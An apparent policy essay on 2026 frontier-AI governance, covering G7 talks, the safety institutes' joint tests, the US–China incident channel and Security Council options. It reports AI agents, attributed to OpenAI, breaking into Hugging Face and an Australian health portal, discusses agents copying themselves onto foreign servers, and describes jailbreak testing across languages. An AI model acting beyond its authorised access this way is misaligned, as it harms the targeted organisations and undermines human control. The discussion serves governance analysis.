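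Frontier risk returned to the G7 agenda in 2026 under France's presidency. In May, digital ministers stressed the need to stay ahead of cyber attacks and of chemical and biological threats, and agreed to discuss how their risk assessment methods compare, according to the British technology department's release *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. At the Evian summit in June, leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, because Trump had just told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

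The finance ministers produced the most practical result. In October they agreed to rehearse their response to AI-driven cyber attacks in tabletop exercises and to revise their emergency manuals afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. Finance ministries and central banks can do this without deciding how developers should behave.

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. According to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report, the United States declined to back the proposal, would not join the other six countries in a statement, and asked them to wait for its own assessment.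 An anonymous White House official called the proposal vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

France ended up with a chair's statement, which doesn't need the other members' approval. 春夏冬 reports that it covers both misuse and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and mentions the high-level group only as an option. It also lists four existing G7 groups that deal with parts of the subject, in the digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy tracks. Some coordination between them seems sensible, so the American complaint about bureaucracy is only partly convincing. Le Hénanff intends to try again in December.

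### Ten members and three joint tests

The network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had taken part in the leaders' meeting at the Seoul summit six months earlier. They set out to develop internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI, and have tested models together three times.

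| Exercise | Who led it | Subject | United States among the listed participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Pilot test of one model | Yes |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Safeguards in different languages | No |
| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cyber) | AI agents | No |

The second exercise best shows how a joint test works. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined the three leaders, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, to test how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Some were requests for help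 with violent or other crimes, invading someone's privacy or infringing intellectual property, and others were jailbreak attempts. Human reviewers and a language model judged the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The human reviewers and the language model sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. The institutes concluded that translators must adapt prompts to the local culture and that reviewers need clearer instructions. For example, a model might refuse to explain a crime but then give half the steps. If French reviewers count that answer as safe and Kenyan reviewers do not, the two countries will report different scores for the same behaviour.

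Agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to compare. For the third exercise, the institutes took tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems with testing methods instead of ranking the models. An agent's score depends on its tools, its time limit and the number of attempts it gets. An institute that allows 20 attempts at a hacking task will usually report more successes than one that allows two. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

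Only the last of the three exercises dealt with anything close to a catastrophic risk, and none covered biological misuse or loss of control. Government staff probably started with public tasks and published models because they can share them with little worry about secrecy.

### New names and narrower remits

Both founding institutes have changed their names and priorities since 2023. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also evaluates foreign AI systems and opposes regulation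 abroad that the administration considers burdensome.

In December 2025, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. British officials said the members were returning to the science of evaluation, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

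The new remits lose little on misuse, since both governments kept the most dangerous cases, but loss of control fits less neatly under either "security" or "innovation". Critics could see the loss of the word "safety" as a retreat. The network's new name may have helped to keep the United States in it, which matters more than the name itself. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, noted that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The members have since published shared guidance on the automated evaluation of language models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).

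### China's counterpart

China had no obvious institute to send when the network first met. Elmgren and Guest raised the question that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched three months later, alongside the Paris summit. Tsinghua University, one of its founders, lists eight institutions behind it, including Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank.

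DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted CnAISDA's launch as a bid to take part in international discussions. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, was sceptical. It described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and thought this might show that Beijing had not yet decided how to approach AI safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* viewed the experts involved more favourably but also saw obstacles to their gaining influence.

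China had no counterpart to the network's safety institutes in November 2024, which explains its absence then but not since. The network grew out of the group of governments that met at leaders' level in Seoul, without China, and its members decide who else may join. The United States is unlikely to agree to admit China. In its account of the network, NIST says the United States wants an approach that promotes innovation, reflects American values and counters authoritarian influence.

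The best reason to admit China is that its companies make many of the open-weight models that people in the network's countries download. If Chinese evaluators had helped design a test, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a bad result as an American attack on a competitor. The institutes could also learn how Chinese evaluators judge answers in Mandarin, one of the ten languages in the second exercise.

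One reasonable objection is that some of CnAISDA's founders, such as the Shanghai laboratory, develop models themselves, so they would be helping to write the tests for their own products. Another is that detailed tasks on pathogens or cyber attacks could give a rival government dangerous knowledge, or help developers train a model to pass the tests. An association without an executive body may also be unable to promise that any Chinese company will run the tests.

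The worry about secrets is weaker for the network than for its individual members, because the members seem to exchange their most sensitive material elsewhere. In October 2026, for example, Britain and Canada agreed to use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reporting on AI security, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). The network could therefore invite CnAISDA to exercises that use public tasks and published models, and keep biological and advanced cyber tests for smaller groups. The network would lose little by doing so, but American opposition would probably still prevent it.

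### Is it easier to agree on methods?

The network's record gives the claim some support. Its members completed three joint tests in nine months and kept working together after the change of government in Washington. They published shared guidance in July 2026, five months after the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. The following October, the same American administration refused to join a G7 statement.

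But the members are mostly allies, so their record is little evidence of whether American and Chinese engineers would agree as easily. They also began with public benchmarks, where little was at stake, and the United States was not listed in two of the three exercises. The French proposal is a better test of the claim, because testing models is technical work too. The United States was willing to help write guidance on how to evaluate a model but not to join a G7 group that would evaluate models and share the results, which suggests that agreement on methods is easy mainly when it doesn't commit anyone to using them.

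The obvious objection is that the tests bind no one. Even if every institute in the network found that a model gives real help with a cyber attack, the model's developer could still release it without breaking any of the network's rules.

The usual reply is that shared tests must come before enforceable limits. If governments agree that no developer may release a model above a certain level of hacking skill, they need to measure that skill in the same way. Otherwise each will be tempted to choose a method that its own companies' models pass. Whether a model was legal would then depend on whether testers gave it two attempts at a task or 20.

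The reply is right about limits on what models can do, but other measures can go ahead without a shared test, such as duties to report an escaped model or protect a model's trained parameters from theft. A good test also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. That decision is for governments, which could keep improving their methods for years without making it.

The Paris Call of November 2026 comes closer to connecting tests with rules. Its signatories see a role for the network in making test results comparable across countries, and they promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, backed by independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Only two of the network's ten members,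 Canada and France, were among the first to sign. The United States, whose government has the most power over the American companies that signed, was not.

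## The case for direct dealing between Washington and Beijing

The United States did not sign the Paris Call, but ten days later President Trump was in Shenzhen discussing AI with Xi Jinping, at their third meeting of 2026. Supporters of such direct dealing want different things from it. The Trump administration wants to keep other governments from restraining American companies, and talks with one rival suit that aim better than a treaty with 192 states. Others want strict limits on frontier AI and think no limit will hold unless the United States and China agree on it first.

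### The administration's argument

Trump set out the American position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, in a speech that also renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI, for official purposes. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins", he said, according to an extract in *Trump* (2026) from RedState, a conservative American news site. If the technology determines which country leads the world, any rule that slows American companies helps China. A rule made at the UN would also give a say to governments whose countries have no frontier developers.

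Trump proposed national oversight instead of global rules. The Justice Department would watch AI closely, and law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to do that". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has similarly argued that the United States cannot afford to fall behind but should keep the ability to intervene, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

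The administration is right that American agencies and courts can compel American developers to act, and that no international body can. But prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law, and a model that could help someone develop a pathogen has to be caught before release. American oversight also can't reach Chinese models, so even a government that rejects global rules has a reason to talk to Beijing.

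Trump also made a weaker argument, which does not address the evidence about what the models can do. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported that he compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming.

### The same two governments, for a different reason

Those who want strict limits have reason to start with Washington and Beijing, because neither government is likely to hold its companies back while the other races ahead. Promises from Finland or Brazil would not change that. A treaty that every other state signed would also leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

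UN Secretary-General António Guterres made part of this argument on the day of Trump's speech. He called for US–China talks like those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, when rivals came to see "the need to manage shared existential risks". He said the governments with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibilities. He still supports a universal forum, so he sees talks between the two powers as a supplement to the UN's work, not a replacement.

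Both arguments support direct talks, but they imply different goals for them. If whoever wins the race wins everything, neither country should agree to slow down, and the most they can usefully do together is avoid accidents. Those who want limits reply that a model beyond anyone's control would harm the winner too. The disagreement is mostly about how likely that is, and Trump and his treasury secretary seem to differ slightly on this.

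### What they agreed in Washington

The leaders agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI, and settled more of the detail when Xi visited Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026) summarized the White House fact sheet in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. The announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify for the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

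According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But Beijing kept "AI" in its own name for the dialogue, so support for the new term seems to have come mainly from the American side.

The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), published after the May meeting, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance for the "common welfare of the international community". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, gave a narrower account to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to avoid misunderstandings, compare ways of testing models and exchange practices for "keeping human judgment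 firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Guo's wording, unlike Bessent's, gives China an opening to bring up American chip controls, since they hold back its AI development. Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Their approaches had differed in much the same way in the first round of talks, in Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as specialised work on managing risk. China seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, rather like earlier climate talks.

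The channel was not yet operating when Trump set off for Asia. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but it was still not operational on 16 November. Until then the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

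### What an incident channel needs

Setting up a telephone line between Washington and Beijing is the easy part. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington might not learn that an American company's AI agent had broken into Chinese computers until Beijing complained.

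A duty to report incidents is awkward for the Trump administration. It is one of the lightest rules a government could impose, but Trump said around the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Companies could report voluntarily, though one that has just lost control of an agent has obvious reasons to delay.

The governments would then need a threshold for warning each other. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents had shown that summer that this could happen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

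Triolo's trigger could produce a warning before anyone was hurt, but officials might have to deal with a stream of minor break-ins. Chan's incidents would be rare enough for officials to take each one seriously, but the warning might come only after a hospital had closed. The governments could use both triggers, with technical staff handling break-ins and senior officials handling serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

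Sisson also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel should work best for accidents, and perhaps for attacks by criminals whom both governments want to stop. A government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to disclose it, although its rival could use the channel to ask.

Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI could probably house the American staff. China's safety association has no secretariat, so Beijing might have to use a ministry. Whoever answers the other side must be able to tell whether an agent is still running and what would stop it.

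The last requirement is protection for sensitive information. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on it. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity network, Chinese engineers trying to stop it would need to know which machines it was using and which software flaw let it in, but not the model's trained parameters or details of its training. American power companies may use the same software, so the warning would also tell China's hackers about an unrepaired flaw in American networks. The governments would need to agree in advance what a warning must contain and what the recipient may do with it. Otherwise, officials might send warnings too vague to be useful.

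### Shenzhen

Bessent was due to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen during the leaders' summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that they planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies, and that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results.

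Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not mention a session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. On the day of the summit, the channel's details were still to be settled in the days ahead, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The delegations may well have discussed AI as planned, but the formal exchange due by November remains unconfirmed.

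The agreement on military decisions goes further than the 2024 one between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much further, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. A drone's choice of target would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to the state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", but did not mention the military in that remark.

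Trump repeated in his speech to the other APEC leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. This position is compatible with an incident channel between Washington and Beijing, but with little else.

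APEC's own text added little. Observers had expected China, as host, to push for AI regulation, but according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), the leaders of the 21 economies only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions of the subject. According to TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, they also encouraged members to address data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of "digital and emerging technologies". These are ordinary crimes rather than frontier risks such as loss of control or an engineered pathogen.

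聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) reports that, according to Taiwan's delegation, negotiators disagreed even over terms including "AI" and "SI", two months after the White House had announced an agreed name. The delegation warned against reading this simply as a quarrel between the United States and China.

### Fast to agree, easy to interrupt

Two governments can move faster than 193. In May Trump and Xi agreed to talk, and in September they agreed on a channel. The UN took much longer to set up its Panel. No parliament had to ratify what Trump and Xi agreed, but building the channel has taken longer than announcing it.

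The talks are also vulnerable to the two countries' other disputes. After the May summit, Fudan University cited a Reuters report that trade negotiators on both sides were coordinating AI matters, and thought this practical because they already met often. But under this arrangement, a trade dispute can crowd out AI. The truce in the trade war runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

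In Shenzhen, disputes over chip controls and alleged spying may have left little time for testing standards. Bessent had spent months pushing for tighter controls on Chinese access to American chips, and the new rule came out hours before he left for the talks. US officials say export controls are not up for negotiation, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials would certainly raise them because they are "the key obstacle to China's AI progress". Bessent also planned to raise allegations of Chinese spying at the chipmaker Nvidia in his own meetings.

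A worse crisis could stop the talks. When the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended its climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones. If Beijing treats AI talks the same way, the incident channel could close during a confrontation, when a runaway model would be easiest to mistake for an attack. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful in periods of tension. For that, it would probably have to be run by engineers with standing orders to answer, rather than by a treasury secretary and a vice premier.

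Direct dealing between Washington and Beijing gives other countries no voice. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a direct line between the two capitals would not have alerted Canberra. The two powers could also choose a reporting threshold that suits them but leaves smaller states uninformed about incidents on those states' own networks. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but an arrangement between two countries would still exclude most of those in his audience.

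### Could warnings lead to limits?

The most serious complaint is that the channel limits nothing. A company's model could set off an alert, and the company could still release it the day after its government correctly notified the other side. The agreement on military decisions is a limit of sorts, but it covers only how armed forces use AI, and neither leader has explained how the other could check compliance.

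Supporters answer that rivals rarely begin by agreeing to limits. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build confidence between them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic way to start is to discuss how each country sees the danger and what it can do within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

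The Cold War offers advocates of direct dealing some encouragement. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments, so the hotline may have had little to do with the ban. Each side could also use its own instruments to detect the other's larger tests in the atmosphere, whereas no instrument in the United States can detect what AI models a company in China is training.

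McGuire himself doubts that much more will follow soon. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

The reply still seems right in one respect. To make the channel work, the two governments must agree on what counts as a serious incident. If they require each other to report any agent that copies itself onto foreign servers, they have agreed that this behaviour is dangerous, and a later limit could use the same definition. They have not yet published a definition. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

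## The Security Council and its permanent members

Any agreement between Trump and Xi will bind only the United States and China. The UN Security Council, where both countries have permanent seats, could make such an agreement binding on all 193 UN members. Greek prime minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis urged the Council in 2025 to "rise to govern the age of AI", as it had once met the challenge of nuclear weapons, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. But permanent members can veto the Council's resolutions, and they include the governments it would most need to restrain.

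### What the Charter allows

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council decide that something threatens peace. The Charter does not define a threat, so the members have wide discretion. In 2014 they decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one, even though it was not an attack. They could make the same finding about runaway AI agents or AI-assisted pathogens without waiting for a disaster.

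Article 41 allows the Council to order measures short of armed force. It lists cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations, but the Council has treated these as examples and has also used the article to set up war crimes tribunals. An order to stop selling advanced chips to a particular country would easily fall within this power. Article 25 makes these decisions binding on member states, including those that voted against them or had no seat on the Council at the time.

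Article 27 of the UN Charter gives the permanent members their veto. In practice an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto, so China or Russia can let a resolution pass without endorsing it. Procedural questions, such as whether to discuss a subject, need only nine votes, and no member can veto them. The Council can therefore debate AI whenever nine members vote to do so, even if the United States objects.

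### Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for a Council rule on AI is resolution 1540. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries through a private network. Existing treaties mainly bound governments and dealt poorly with smugglers or terrorists. The Council unanimously adopted the resolution that April to fill this gap.

The resolution gave every state three main duties. States must not support non-state actors (people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority) who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to help or finance others who do. They must also control related materials through secure storage, border checks and export controls. Each state decides the details in its own law and reports to a committee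 of the Council's members.

The Council voted about seven months after President George W. Bush called for such a resolution, but compliance has been much slower. States were supposed to report within six months. After two years, 129 of the UN's 191 members had done so, according to the committee's 2006 report, and by its 2022 review 185 of 193 had. These figures overstate compliance, since a government can file a report that lists very few laws. The committee's reviews have found lasting gaps, including in how states secure biological materials. The committee does not investigate violations, and no state has faced sanctions merely for having weak laws.

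Countries would probably also be slow to carry out a similar rule on AI. The Council could impose the duty quickly, but the countries with the weakest laws might take ten years to act on it.

### Three debates before 2026

The Council has held four formal meetings on AI. Its presidency rotates monthly and lets each member choose a subject, and Britain, the United States, South Korea and France used their turns to convene these meetings. China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, but neither it nor Russia convened any of the four.

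| Meeting | Chair | Briefers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, British foreign secretary | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
| 24 September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, president of South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford |
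| 23 September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

In 2023, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should discuss AI. He preferred expert talks in specialised forums and said these talks could take several years.

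The American position changed most. At the December 2024 meeting, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked Blinken for American leadership in AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

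The 2025 debate was mostly about lawful military use and AI's value in preventing conflict. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, warned of miscalculation, unintended escalation and chatbots that stir up conflict. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted the Council to promote safeguards that keep people in charge of military AI. Bengio took part by video, but there was no separate meeting on his main subject, loss of control over frontier models, until a year later.

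### What the company leaders asked for

That meeting, on 23 September 2026, was the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which convened it, argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for good or harm, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. A European diplomat gave another reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, asking whether interactions between algorithms might one day start a war. France's argument was stronger, because the Council had already decided in resolution 1540 that the spread of biological and chemical weapons threatens peace.

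Amodei told the members that misuse and loss of control were too serious to leave to ministries of economy or technology, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. He said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary but that no single company could manage these risks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his three proposals for international cooperation:

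- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems of evaluation and verification, so that states can assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying states of incidents that matter for global security.

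The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons, with or without AI, but it has no system for verifying compliance. Amodei's first proposal, the ban, would therefore change little for governments without his second, verification, which is far harder to agree on.

Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align those systems with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. That rule would be demanding if someone other than the company judged the evidence. He also asked for common standards, rapid incident reporting and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and engineers to share newly found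 weaknesses.

The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Altman wanted governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape the most important decisions. The Security Council is an odd venue for this because China and Russia, neither of them a democracy in his sense, hold two of its five vetoes.

Delangue was there because OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, Hugging Face, in July. He thought the greatest danger was "asymmetry", where attackers have powerful AI and defenders don't, or where only a few companies and countries have it. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, called for more open-source AI and suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools refused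 more requests. This example supports his case for cyber defence, but a model that refuses fewer requests also helps attackers, and it is much harder to see how open models would help defend a population against a new pathogen.

Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get official permission for their work. Licensing was the most far-reaching of the briefers' requests. The Council has no staff who could examine a model, but it could in principle order each state to set up a licensing authority, as it ordered states in 2004 to control exports.

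All four wanted better reporting of incidents. The US and Chinese governments announced a channel for that purpose within days, but outside the Council.

### How the permanent members replied

Kratsios told the Council that the advance of AI was no reason to pause it "or to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted international bodies to share best practices and help countries build their own expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. His argument is less convincing because the United States had voted seven months earlier against appointing a scientific panel whose job is to help governments understand AI.

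MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also described an American alternative, pointing to the government's work with frontier developers on testing, its clearinghouses for software flaws and its clarification of existing criminal law. He said that elected representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

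China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Most of the reported remarks, however, concerned American conduct. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and condemned exclusive groups that make other countries choose sides. He also told technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight. On military AI, he said humans must always make the final decision, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, which is a weaker position than proposing it.

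Russia often votes with China but differs from it on AI. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that reducing the risks meant, above all, keeping AI under human control, and that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He said international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted by governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, while Russia wants the UN to discuss AI without anyone being able to outvote it. Russia also has no frontier developers to protect.

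Russia is less attached to consensus in the General Assembly, where it has no veto. In November 2026 it put a draft on non-military AI to a vote in the Assembly's economic committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. The draft warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections. CNews counts 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release. In 2024 the Assembly had adopted without a vote the American and Chinese resolutions, which also excluded military AI.

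Britain and France were the most open to international rules. France's Barrot compared AI with the atom and urged states to write common rules within the UN. According to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that companies could not be left to prevent catastrophe alone, but he planned to seek common global standards through the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Neither minister seems to have proposed a binding resolution.

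No Council resolution or presidential statement on frontier AI appears to have followed by late November. A presidential statement is read out by the president on behalf of the whole Council. It is not binding, but all fifteen members must agree to it, so in one respect it is harder to get than a resolution. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism that September, after tense talks partly about new language on technology.

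On 24 November, two months after the company leaders spoke, the Council returned to how AI affects ordinary wars, in a debate that Latvia had called on technology and conflict. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) lists the debate's subjects as early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and recovery after war. Russia's ambassador said that no form of AI could replace people in building trust between warring parties, TASS reported. Fu warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to the Egyptian site El Balad.

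### A resolution on AI-assisted biological weapons

France could propose that every state must make it a crime for anyone outside government to use AI to develop a biological weapon, or to knowingly help someone else do so. Resolution 1540 already requires states to forbid much of this, since someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen is still trying to make a biological weapon. The new text would establish that supplying or altering a model can count as help, and it would press states with incomplete laws to fill the gaps. It would also let police in some countries act earlier, for example when a suspect has removed a model's safeguards and begun planning but has not yet bought any materials.

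The United States could probably accept this version. It sponsored resolution 1540, and the new text would leave lawmaking to national parliaments, as Kratsios recommended. Trump also proposed in 2025 to use AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The word "knowingly" would be crucial, because a company that publishes an open-weight model does not know who will download it and so would commit no crime. If the text criminalized carelessness as well, American and Chinese developers would both risk prosecution, and either government might veto it.

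China would probably want a guarantee of peaceful uses and no power to seize goods. In 2004 it voted for a resolution after insisting on the removal of a reference to interdiction, the stopping and searching of shipments. It could vote for this one with similar changes.

A Russian veto is more likely, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Russia has accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2022 it asked the Council to investigate, but only China supported the request. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. Russia might insist on wording about those laboratories before letting a resolution pass. It might also block a text that mostly restates the law. In April 2024 it vetoed a resolution that reminded states of a treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

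France could improve the resolution's chances by leaving the work to the committee set up under resolution 1540, whose mandate runs until 2032, because no new body would be needed. But even a successful resolution would not cover a state's own weapons programme or a model that escapes its developer's control without anyone intending harm.

### A limit on frontier training

A second resolution might forbid developers from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power until independent experts had approved their safety plan. The United States would almost certainly veto it under President Trump, and quite likely under a president who worried more about catastrophic risk. American companies carry out much of the training that the limit would stop, and if the resolution had no expiry date, the United States could end it only through another resolution, which China or Russia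 could veto.

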